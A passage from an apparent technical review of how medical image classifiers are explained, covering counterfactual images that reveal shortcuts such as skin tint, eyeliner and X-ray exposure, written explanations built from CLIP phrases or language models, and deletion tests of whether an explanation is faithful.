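The third condition limits how much the generator changes. The researchers lowered its weight from 100 to 3 to make the differences visible to people. The size of the visible differences therefore depends on this setting as well as on the classifier.

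DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator, which in an earlier version of the method compared generated images with real images that had received a particular prediction. If photographs with high melanoma scores often contain rulers, that comparison rewards the generator for adding rulers to malignant images, even if the classifier ignores rulers. Their discriminator instead compares generated images with real images of every kind, which removes this incentive.

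Two dermatologists then compared a benign and a malignant version of each lesion without knowing which was which. If the generator adds the same flaw to every image, the flaw appears in both versions, so the dermatologists are less likely to mistake it for a cue. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could still extend. Each dermatologist examined 192 pairs per classifier. At about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs, each spent 24 hours across all the classifiers.

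The table shows the main differences and the prediction they usually favoured.

| Difference | Prediction favoured | Established sign of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | malignant, with one exception | yes |
| More colours in the lesion | malignant | yes |
| Atypical pigment network | malignant | yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | malignant | yes |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | malignant | no |
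| More prominent skin grooves | benign (Scanoma and ModelDerm) | no |
| Hair, in dermatoscope images | benign | no |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | no |
| Pinker surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | no |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. ModelDerm was the only classifier in the table that associated darker lesions with benign predictions. It did so in dermatoscope images, which its training data did not include.

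Reimers and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that two other classifiers used skin colour but not lesion colour. Both studies can be right, because they examined different classifiers and used different methods. The generator changes the lesion itself, whereas Reimers and colleagues tested for a statistical relation.

The pinker skin often looked like a tint over the whole image, so the researchers tested its effect without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images with a fixed formula. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest reported change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm, enough to turn a score of 0.60 into a benign prediction at a threshold of 0.5. A different lamp or camera setting could cause a similar tint.

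This check also shows that the frequency of a difference is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm reacted most strongly to the colour shift. Some changes are easier to see than others, and a change can be common in the counterfactual images because it is easy for the generator to make.

The formula could test colour because a program can change colour without redrawing the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues note that no existing technique could reliably add or remove an atypical pigment network. The evidence is therefore stronger for the pink tint than for the properties that matter most to dermatologists.

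Darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret. It was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it stood out most for SIIM-ISIC, whose training data showed only light skin. Sometimes only the skin next to the lesion darkened, making the lesion look larger, and sometimes all the skin did. The generator does not separate dark skin from dim lighting, so the images can't show whether the classifier depends on skin tone. But the researchers point out that patients with dark skin could be affected either way, because camera makers often tune their products to reproduce light skin well.

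The dermatologists also judged which version of each lesion looked more like a melanoma. Their judgments matched Scanoma's output most closely, although other classifiers predicted the diagnoses more accurately. A classifier that responds to edited lesions much as experts do is therefore not necessarily the most useful one.

### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly by Google researchers, covers eight prediction tasks in photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. It uses StylEx, a GAN whose code has many coordinates, each ideally controlling one visible feature. The generator is trained to produce images that give the same classifier output and similar activations as the originals, which encourages it to reproduce subtle details that the classifier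 uses.

The program raises and lowers each coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and measures how much the prediction changes. It then ranks the coordinates by the share of images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15. Because the program changes one coordinate at a time, a striking change is less likely to hide a subtle one, which can happen when a generator alters everything at once.

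An ophthalmologist examined the results for the eye photographs, and a chest radiologist those for the X-rays. Machine-learning engineers and social scientists joined them to discuss why each feature might be useful to the classifier. These are some of the differences that raised a prediction:

| Prediction | Difference that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflection | known signs |
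| High blood pressure | narrower retinal arteries | known association |
| Smoker | wider retinal veins | known association |
| Low haemoglobin | less prominent vessels on the eye | known association |
| Low haemoglobin | thicker eyeliner | confounding by sex and age |
| High blood sugar | paler eyelid margin | possibly a gland disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | enlarged left side of the heart | known sign |
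| Abnormal chest X-ray | darker image | possibly the type of X-ray |

Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was female. Eyeliner can therefore help predict low haemoglobin in this dataset, but relying on it would skew predictions for a healthy woman who wears it or an anaemic man who doesn't.

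The darker X-rays have a less obvious explanation. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and the exposure of these images varies more. The panel suggested that the classifier might associate a dark image with a portable machine, and therefore with a sicker patient. Lang and colleagues propose training separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays. A classifier trained only on portable images can't use the type of machine as a cue, though it could still use differences in exposure among them.

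The paper is inconsistent about why some images are darker. Its results section calls them over-exposed, but its abstract attributes the abnormal predictions to underexposure. On conventional X-ray film, more exposure makes the image darker, while digital systems usually rescale the brightness afterwards. Determining the cause therefore requires records of how the hospital took and processed the images.

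Surprisingly, a thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is common in old age, made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, even though the relevant blood measure tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy and that the ring therefore predicted lower blood sugar in this group. If so, the classifier could make the wrong prediction in a clinic that keeps its sick patients.

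Some of the classifiers were too weak to reveal much about the diseases. The researchers wanted an AUC of at least about 0.8, but four of the eight fell short, with 0.70 for high blood sugar, 0.71 for smoking, 0.78 for high blood pressure and 0.79 for low haemoglobin. StylEx can still describe such a classifier correctly. But if a classifier often ranks a healthy patient above a sick one, its reliance on a pale eyelid margin is weak evidence that the margin is a new sign of diabetes.

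The program also discards coordinates that move predictions in opposite directions on different images, because they can produce unrealistic images. This may remove real effects. In Mihai and Groza's classifier of retinal photographs, both very low and very high brightness favoured "bad". Brightening a dark photograph would therefore make a "good" prediction more likely, while brightening an already bright one would make it less likely. A filter for consistent effects could discard brightness, even though it affects the prediction in both cases.

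### Predicting race from chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, drew attention to networks that predict a patient's recorded race from medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* notes that these predictions are accurate for chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. Their accuracy is surprising because race is a social category with imprecise boundaries, and radiologists do not normally read it from a scan.

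Lang and colleagues trained a similar classifier on X-rays from Boston. It distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.96. Using StylEx, they found three features that affected its predictions. More conspicuous bones made the prediction "Black" more likely, while a larger upper lung volume and a higher collarbone made it less likely. Studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel warned against assuming a biological cause, because nutrition and other living conditions also affect bones.

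A higher collarbone made the classifier less likely to predict "Black", the opposite of what the panel expected. Collarbones tend to appear higher in X-rays from portable machines, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they have higher hospitalisation rates. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the portable X-rays in this dataset contained relatively more White patients than the standard ones did. The panel also considered curvature of the spine, but that too would have linked a higher collarbone to "Black". Lang and colleagues leave the question open.

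*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. These results don't show that the same is true of chest X-rays, from which networks predict race more accurately.

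A more direct test for an acquisition shortcut is to process the same X-ray in several ways, such as with different display windows or crops. The patient stays the same, so any change in the predicted race must come from the processing. Researchers would still need to check whether processing settings differ between racial groups in the training data, because a network might react to an unfamiliar display window even if every hospital in that data had used the same window.

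Researchers can apply the same test to a diagnosis, where the consequences are more serious. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, which can leave a sick person without treatment. Suppose a classifier reports an abnormality for scores above 0.5, and a lighter image lowers every score by 0.05. A sick patient who would normally score 0.53 then scores 0.48 and counts as healthy. If a hospital that mostly serves Black patients produces lighter images, Black patients will have more missed diagnoses, even if the classifier has learned nothing about race.

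Race, like any other property, can be decodable from a network's activations without affecting the network's diagnosis. Accurate prediction of race from them is therefore only a warning that the network could use race as a shortcut.

### Changes that the generator or the experts miss

A counterfactual image can show only what its generator can draw. If a GAN rarely reproduces fine hairs, its images won't reveal that a classifier relies on them. DeGrave and colleagues redesigned their generator partly to preserve such details, and then found that hair influenced several classifiers. They also trained some generators a second time and found that the same properties differed between the benign and malignant versions. Random training effects are therefore unlikely to explain these differences, but two generators with the same design can both fail to draw the same details.

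The choice of images is another limitation. DeGrave and colleagues kept a lesion only if the altered versions for all five classifiers were free of obvious flaws and produced the intended predictions. This made the classifiers comparable but left only 92 photographs from a collection of 889. The findings may be less reliable for images that the generators could not alter convincingly.

People can also overlook a change or fail to name it. The two dermatologists could write down any difference they noticed, which is better than choosing from a fixed list, but they had learned to look for pigment networks and coloured veils and might miss a faint regular pattern left by compression. Lang and colleagues report that their experts could sometimes see a change but not describe it. In such cases, the counterfactual image affects the classifier's prediction but does not explain it in words.

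Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one opaque network with another. When a tumour appears in the altered image, it may be there because the classifier requires it or because the generator has learned that diseased scans contain tumours. Their method uses no generator:

1. Collect images that the classifier labels as diseased. In each, find a smallest set of pixels that is enough for this prediction when everything else is masked.
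2. For a new image labelled healthy, find the most similar diseased image and take the intensities of its decisive pixels.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the new image and move its pixels step by step towards these intensities.
4. If the prediction does not change, try a larger rectangle. Stop when the classifier answers "diseased" or the image has changed too much.

They tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images that classifiers had labelled negative. The altered images stayed closer to the originals than images from generative methods did. The classifier had missed a tumour in one brain scan, and the method showed a small change that would have made the classifier report one.

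The method shows clearly which pixels changed, but it can copy only how dark or light a tumour is, not its texture, because it sorts the borrowed intensities and discards their positions. The result also may not look like a disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to find out what the classifier responds to, even if a doctor would consider the change meaningless.

### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

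Newer studies often replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Diffusion models can produce detailed images and follow written instructions. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) use such instructions so that experts don't have to name the differences afterwards. A vision-language model first lists properties that might matter, from broad ones to their subtypes. A diffusion model then edits the images to add each property, and the program keeps the edits that most raise the average score for a class.

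For a classifier of retinal diseases, this method found properties such as a macular hole, a gap in the centre of the retina. StylEx found mainly more general properties, such as exudates, which are yellowish deposits. But the new method can find only properties on its list, and each label describes the instruction for an edit, which may also change other things in the image. If the instruction "macular hole" also darkens the rest of the retina, part of the effect on the classifier may come from the change in brightness.

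*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes a diffusion model that follows the gradients of a disease classifier. The model can turn a healthy retina into a diseased one by adding lesions, while preserving the vessel pattern that identifies the patient. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers compared its images with those of another method, and the paper reports that experts found its images realistic. Their judgement concerns plausibility, and a realistic lesion can include details that the classifier ignores, because the diffusion model has learned which features usually occur together.

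The results of both diffusion studies match Lang and colleagues' finding that classifiers of eye images respond to recognised signs of disease. Neither study repeats the audits of skin-lesion or chest X-ray classifiers, so they do not test the findings about pink tints, dark skin and exposure. Their methods may also be less likely to reveal such shortcuts, because a list of medically relevant properties may not include the colour of the lamp, and a generator designed to add convincing lesions is unlikely to change the exposure instead.

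## Putting the explanation into sentences

Most readers find "the region is bright and coarse" easier to use than a list of activations. But a language model can write that sentence without any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.80, and a researcher shows the X-ray and the score to a language model that accepts images. The language model can describe the pale, patchy area in one lung, and it has learned from medical texts that pneumonia causes such areas. Its sentence may describe the X-ray well, but it would be the same if the network had based its score on a marker in the corner of the image.

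A written explanation depends on what information passes from the classifier to the text. Some methods translate the classifier's activations into phrases, and others give heatmaps to a language model. A third kind trains a text generator so that the classifier's activations can be recovered from the generated sentences.

### From features to phrases

Text-to-Concept, which Moayeri and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses CLIP as a dictionary, because CLIP gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. An ordinary classifier's features have no such link to language, so Text-to-Concept trains an aligner:

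h(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of features that the classifier computes for an image, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training chooses W and b so that h(z) comes as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. This requires images but no captions. The program then compares h(z) with CLIP's vectors for many candidate phrases and prints those with the highest cosine similarity.

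The comparison leaves out the weights that turn the features into class scores, so the phrases describe what can be decoded from the features rather than what the classifier uses. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows a photograph that a network labelled "cat", for which Text-to-Concept printed "cushions". For a prediction of "person", Text-to-Concept printed "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

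Their own method, TEXTER, tries to isolate the features that matter before translating them:

1. Turn the features into a sparse list with a sparse autoencoder.
2. Estimate how much each entry contributes to the class score with integrated gradients, and keep the six largest contributors.
3. Generate an artificial "concept image" that activates these six entries as strongly as possible.
4. Run crops of the concept image through the classifier and the aligner, and print the phrases most similar to the result.

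For the "person" photograph, TEXTER printed "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

Both methods can output only phrases from a prepared bank. In these experiments, the bank usually held 130 phrases per predicted class. A language model generated 100 from the class name alone, and a vision-language model generated 30 from the photograph and the class name. Even a random choice from such a bank can sound reasonable, so random phrases are a useful baseline.

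Yamauchi and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the chosen phrases fitted an image. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Choice of phrases | Similarity to the concept image | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2306 | 0.3079 |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.2309 | 0.3174 |
| TEXTER | 0.2376 | 0.3108 |

Each method does better on the kind of image used to choose its phrases, so neither column shows which explanation is more faithful. The differences are also small, perhaps because every text in the comparison included the class name.

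In a less circular test, a separate network located the area each phrase refers to, and the researchers gradually deleted that area from the photograph. For ResNet-50, the result was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.308 with Text-to-Concept's and 0.300 with random phrases, where lower values mean the class score fell faster. This is modest evidence in TEXTER's favour, but the researchers acknowledge that deletion can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because the two phrases cover much the same pixels.

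If TEXTER described the X-ray as "a bright and coarse region", "region" would be unsupported, because the phrases contain no information about position. "Coarse" could come from the concept image instead of the X-ray, because the algorithm that draws concept images tends to repeat patterns, which creates texture. TEXTER averages over six crops to reduce this effect, but a crop of a repetitive image can still look coarse.

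### Scoring a phrase by its effect on the prediction

The same researchers later replaced similarity with a measure of influence. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, call the method FaithTrace. It moves the features slightly towards a phrase and computes the change in the class score:

I(t) = g(z + εv) − g(z) ≈ ε ∇g(z) · v

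The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the phrase, and I(t) is its influence.
- z is the list of features for the image.
- g(z) is the score of the predicted class, before its conversion to a probability.
- v is the direction, scaled to length 1, in which the similarity between h(z) and the phrase rises fastest.
- ε is a small step size.
- ∇g(z) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the features.

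FaithTrace ranks the phrases by ∇g(z) · v, which the paper calls the directional score. The calculation is the same as for the sensitivity in TCAV, but the direction comes from a phrase instead of a set of concept photographs. With the aligner above, v is proportional to

Wᵀ(p − sq)

Here p is CLIP's vector for the phrase and q is h(z), both scaled to length 1, and s is their cosine similarity. Subtracting sq removes the part of p that the image already matches. Wᵀ, the table of weights with rows and columns swapped, maps the remainder back into the classifier's feature space.

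The drawback of this subtraction is that a phrase's directional score can leave out a property the phrase names. Suppose a network has only two features, brightness and coarseness, and the aligner leaves them unchanged. The X-ray patch is bright and smooth, so z is (3, 0) and q is (1, 0). The phrase "bright and coarse" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to q is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), so v is (0, 1). If the gradient is (2, 0.5), the directional score is 0.5, which reflects only coarseness.

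The phrase's positive score comes entirely from coarseness, which the patch lacks. Brightness adds nothing to the phrase's score, even though it affects the class score four times as strongly. The effect will rarely be this extreme in real networks because they have hundreds of features. But a high directional score still means only that more of a property would raise the class score, not that the property is in the image or produced the current score. Scoring "bright" and "coarse" separately, and measuring both in the image, would reveal the error in this example.

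Yamauchi and colleagues compared the first phrase from each method on 1,000 photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Choice of phrases | Mean directional score | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-to-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

FaithTrace was bound to score highest on the first test because it prints the phrase with the highest directional score, and the other methods choose from the same bank. A second test used larger steps along v, up to 32% of the length of z, and measured how far the predicted class's score exceeded the next highest. FaithTrace did best again, but this test largely repeats the first because ResNet-50's class score is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

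By this measure, moving the features towards Text-to-Concept's best phrase would lower the class score in 39% of cases. For one transformer, TEXTER's best phrase had a negative score in 62.5% of cases, more often than Text-to-Concept's did.

The figure for random phrases raises a doubt about the measure itself. A language model had proposed most of these phrases as typical of the class, yet 85.5% of them had negative scores. ResNet-50 may ignore or penalise many typical features, but it seems more likely that many of the directions represent their phrases poorly. As a check, the researchers moved features along v and generated images from the results. The direction for "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feather-like patterns. This is encouraging, but a few images don't show how often the directions are right. For "bright", a researcher could brighten the original X-rays and test whether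 their features move along v.

FaithTrace may be most useful for finding shortcuts. When a network mistook a jay for a little blue heron, the other two methods printed "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", both with slightly negative scores. FaithTrace printed "wetland habitat", which scored 0.059. Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background may explain the mistake. Replacing the background and running the network again would test this.

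### Language models that narrate maps

A language model can write text that is more fluent than a list of phrases, but it can also add information that the classifier didn't provide. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, the results of concept relevance propagation. This method works backwards from a class score and divides it among the filters of a convolutional network. For each of the five most relevant filters, the method supplies a relevance value, a heatmap and example images that strongly involve the filter.

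GPT-4o first names the pattern that the example images share. It then receives the original image, the predicted class, the heatmap and the relevance value, and explains how the pattern relates to the prediction. Finally, it summarises these explanations without any images as input.

For a photograph that the network labelled "American chameleon", the summary attributes 40.62% to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to "rough, scaly texture" and 8.14% to circular holes. These figures add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be shares of the relevance of the five selected filters only. A reader could easily mistake "40.62%" for a share of the whole prediction.

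The names can also go beyond the evidence. One filter's example images showed wooden sticks in parallel rows. In a photograph labelled "cheeseburger", its heatmap covered the French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that the network had recognised French fries, which often accompany cheeseburgers. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a filter responding to parallel sticks was relevant where the fries were. GPT-4o is instructed to look for a learned association even if the named pattern is absent from the image, which encourages such conclusions.

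Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations of eight photographs. Participants agreed in 78% of answers that the name fitted the example images, but in only 61% that the description identified the highlighted area. They found the explanation useful in 92% of answers for the most relevant filter and in 56–58% for the other four. The first two questions test whether the text matches the maps, but none of the questions can establish whether the network used the named property, because participants could not test the network.

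In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) give the language model much less information. Their network classifies brain MRI images into three tumour types, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produces a heatmap. A program turns the heatmap into a sharp-edged region and lays it over a brain atlas to identify the anatomical structures it covers. The language model receives a file with the predicted tumour type, the names of the network and the heatmap method, and the share of the region in each structure, but nothing about brightness, texture or shape.

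The region depends on the dataset's tumour outline as well as the classifier. For each image, the program tries different cut-offs for the heatmap and keeps the one that best matches the outline. No such outline exists for a new patient. Even with this help, the mean Dice score was only 0.384. If the region and the tumour were the same size, only 38% of each would overlap the other, so the named structures can easily be wrong.

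In one of the resulting reports, the language model wrote that the prediction of a meningioma agrees with the visual evidence, because the highlighted areas near the brain's surface and its membranes are typical of such tumours. But the model had not received the image or the heatmap, and the file format has no entry for the membranes. Its instructions were to comment on the plausibility of the prediction "given the visual evidence", and it probably drew on textbook knowledge about meningiomas to do so.

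Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports of three language models for variety of vocabulary, readability and coherence between sentences. These measures do not test accuracy, so a fluent report about the wrong tumour could score as well as a correct one. They acknowledge that no radiologist or neuro-oncologist has assessed the reports' clinical usefulness.

In both systems, a heatmap gives some support for the location in a sentence like "the region is bright and coarse", but "bright" and "coarse" are less well supported. If all of a filter's example images show bright, coarse patches, GPT-4o will probably name both properties, even if the filter responds only to brightness. In the brain-tumour system, the language model would have to invent both words or infer them from the diagnosis.

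### Sentences that preserve the classifier's features

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, train the text generator itself to retain information from the classifier. Their system explains a classifier that detects several diseases in chest X-rays. It uses the classifier's features and predictions to produce one sentence for each predicted diagnosis. During training, each sentence exists only as a code of 768 numbers. A separate network generates a small grey image from this code, which the classifier processes.

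Training reduces the distance

‖F(x) − (1/n) Σₖ F(D(eₖ))‖

x is the original X-ray, F gives the classifier's activations in one layer, n is the number of sentences, eₖ is the code of sentence k and D is the network that generates the images. The formula averages over the sentences because the original activations contain information about all the predicted diseases together. If the codes left out something that strongly affects these activations, the generated images would be less likely to reproduce those activations.

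The classifier's prediction for each drawing should also match its original prediction for that diagnosis, even if the original was wrong. To keep the language plausible, the codes should resemble those of a few sentences from radiologists' reports. Five sentences per diagnosis were enough.

The table compares versions of the system with an earlier one that learned from a reference sentence for every training example. "Evidence match" runs from 0 to 100 and measures whether a sentence mentions the same signs, such as a lung opacity, that the classifier predicted. For the last column, a vision-language model found the area of the X-ray that each sentence describes, and the researchers covered it.

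| Training | Evidence match | Predictions changed by covering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sentence for every example | 10.4 | 97.6% |
| Five sentences per diagnosis | 7.6 | 92.0% |
| The same, with feature recovery | 9.3 | 92.5% |
| The same, with feature and prediction recovery | 9.4 | 91.5% |

Feature recovery improved the evidence match but hardly affected the covering test. The system trained on full reference sentences did best on that test, although Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that such training makes explanations unfaithful. The comparison is not quite fair, because that system explains a different classifier, trained together with its text generator. Covering random areas of the same size would show how many predictions change just because part of the X-ray is missing.

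The evidence match is low in every version, at about 10 out of 100. Failures on rare signs probably explain part of this low score, because the measure gives rare signs the same weight as common ones, and about 77% of the reference sentences mention a lung opacity. The classifier was also weak, with an AUC of 0.65. Training it together with the text generator raised the AUC to 0.67, but the sentences then explain the new classifier rather than the original one.

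In another test, the vision-language model guessed the classifier's prediction correctly in 90.5% of cases from the sentence alone and in 82.5% from the X-ray alone. The test is a poor measure of the reasons in the sentence, since a phrase such as "findings consistent with pneumonia" reveals the prediction without giving a reason.

Another weakness of the method is that its training conditions apply to the codes and not to the words, which a separate decoder produces from the codes only after training. A code could record exactly how bright a patch is while the decoder writes only "opacity", much as a score in a concept bottleneck model can carry hidden information. The drawing network learns alongside the text generator, so the two could also learn to use "coarse" for something other than its usual meaning. Turning the words back into a code and measuring the recovery again would test whether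 the sentence itself contains the information.

The reference sentences also influence the wording. To make a version for patients, the researchers had GPT-4o simplify the reference sentences and then retrained the system. In one example, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas". An opacity is a pale area in an X-ray, so the simpler sentence names a different image property.

### Agreement with experts

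Another way to evaluate a written explanation is to compare it with expert knowledge. The most detailed recent example is *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, in which Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers of entire tissue slides. Their method, SCOPE, uses a bank of 989 terms, such as "necrosis", and a version of CLIP trained on pathology images. The classifier works directly on this CLIP model's vectors, so SCOPE needs no aligner.

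SCOPE represents a slide's vector u as a sum of a few concept vectors cⱼ with positive weights wⱼ, plus a remainder r:

u = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + r

The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the entries of u. With β as the list of those weights, and apart from a constant, the score is

β · u = Σⱼ wⱼ(β · cⱼ) + β · r

Each term wⱼ(β · cⱼ) is one concept's contribution to the score. If "clear cytoplasm" has a weight of 0.4 and its β · c is 5, it contributes 2. The last term is the part of the score that no concept explains. The contributions are then combined over many slides, and a language model turns them into a short description of a class.

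To test these descriptions, the researchers chose seven classification tasks with well-known visual differences, and pathologists curated reference descriptions for 11 classes. A language model acts as judge. Precision is the share of an explanation's content that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the explanation covers. If three of five claims are correct and they cover three of the six in the reference, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

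F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is about 0.55. The table shows the average F1 for different ways of choosing the concepts:

| Choice of concepts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity with every term | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms | 0.31 |
| Sparse sum for each small piece of the slide | 0.47 |
| Sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

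Using similarity with every term did no better than chance, because many related terms scored high at once. In a sparse sum, including "clear cytoplasm" leaves less for its near-synonyms to explain. The low random score suggests that the language model did not write textbook descriptions regardless of the concepts. SCOPE's score ranged from 0.38 for a bile duct cancer to 0.69 for a common kidney cancer.

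A pathologist also scored some of the explanations claim by claim. The pathologist's scores correlated with the automatic judge's at 0.87, which supports using the judge in place of an expert. The correlation does not show that either set of scores measures faithfulness, because the reference describes the disease rather than the classifier. If a classifier relied on the colour of the stain, a faithful explanation would mention the stain and get a low score.

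Agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility, as the dermatologists' scores for heatmaps did. It can still provide indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier is accurate at several hospitals and only the known signs distinguish the classes, a faithful explanation should mention some of them. But SCOPE is intended for tasks whose visual signs nobody knows, so there are no known signs to compare its explanations with. For this reason, Lazard and colleagues call their descriptions hypotheses for experts to validate.

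### Wording that matches the evidence

The methods above support different statements about the same X-ray:

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| A language model described the X-ray | "The patch looks bright and coarse." |
| The features are similar to a phrase in CLIP's space | "The network's features resemble those of images that fit the word 'bright'." |
| The phrase has a positive directional score | "A small shift of the features towards 'bright' would raise the pneumonia score." |
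| A filter with bright example images has high relevance | "A filter that responds to these bright images contributed to the score." |
| An experimenter darkened the patch, and the score fell | "Darkening the patch lowered the pneumonia score." |

Only the last statement comes close to meaning that the score was high because the patch was bright, and only if darkening the patch changed little besides its brightness.

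A useful sentence also says what the comparison is. "Bright" could mean brighter than the opposite lung, brighter than in the average patient, or bright under the current display settings. The sentence should give the size of the effect as a number, because "strongly influenced" could describe a change of 0.05 or 0.50.

Most trained classifiers give the same score every time they process the same image, so the uncertainty for a single X-ray comes mainly from the choice of alteration. The experimenter can darken the patch in several reasonable ways and report the range of results. To make a general claim about the classifier, the experimenter needs many patients and a confidence interval.

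Suppose that darkening the patch to match the opposite lung lowers the score from 0.80 to between 0.51 and 0.60, depending on the method, and smoothing its texture leaves the score between 0.78 and 0.80. The explanation could then read: "Darkening the pale patch to the level of the opposite lung lowered the pneumonia score from 0.80 to between 0.51 and 0.60. Smoothing its texture lowered the score by at most 0.02." The word "coarse" no longer appears as a reason, although it may still describe the X-ray correctly.

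A program can insert such results into a fixed sentence without a language model. If a language model rewrites the sentence for patients, the program can at least check that the numbers are unchanged and that the new text mentions only measured properties. A person still has to check the meaning, because a word list could miss a change such as "opacity" becoming "widened areas".

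## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A researcher can check a melanoma classifier's predictions against biopsy results, but no such reference exists for its explanations. A dermatologist can label a lesion's border as irregular, but she can't tell from the photograph whether the network used the border. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes the truth about the data, such as which signs indicate melanoma, from the truth about the model, which is whatever influences its predictions, including shortcuts. A faithful explanation has to match the truth about the model.

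Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and they disagree about how. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and several comparisons that found many common metrics unreliable. For explanations by image properties, the main tests are deleting something and measuring the drop in the score, transplanting concepts from one image to another, randomising the network, and training a network on artificial images whose deciding property is known.

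### Deleting regions of a breast scan

The importance of a part S of an image x is the drop in the class score f when an experimenter removes that part:

importance = f(x) − f(x without S)

To test a heatmap, a program removes small patches of the image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the network's confidence after each step. The deletion score is the average confidence over all steps. A lower score means the confidence fell faster, which is evidence that the heatmap is faithful.

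The program has to put something in place of each patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied how this choice affects the result. They tested seven heatmap methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". For the five methods that draw a separate map for each class, they compared four ways of removing a patch. "Black" and "white" are intensities far outside the range of the test scans. The third option is the lowest intensity in the scan itself. With attention masking, the transformer leaves the patch out of its calculations, so no replacement is necessary. These are the deletion scores on 116 test scans:

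| Order of deletion | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the best two methods in every column. They swap places, but their scores never differ by more than 0.01, which is well within the confidence intervals. The order of the other three is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives GMAR a score of about 0.45 under attention masking instead of 0.412, which would move it to last place.

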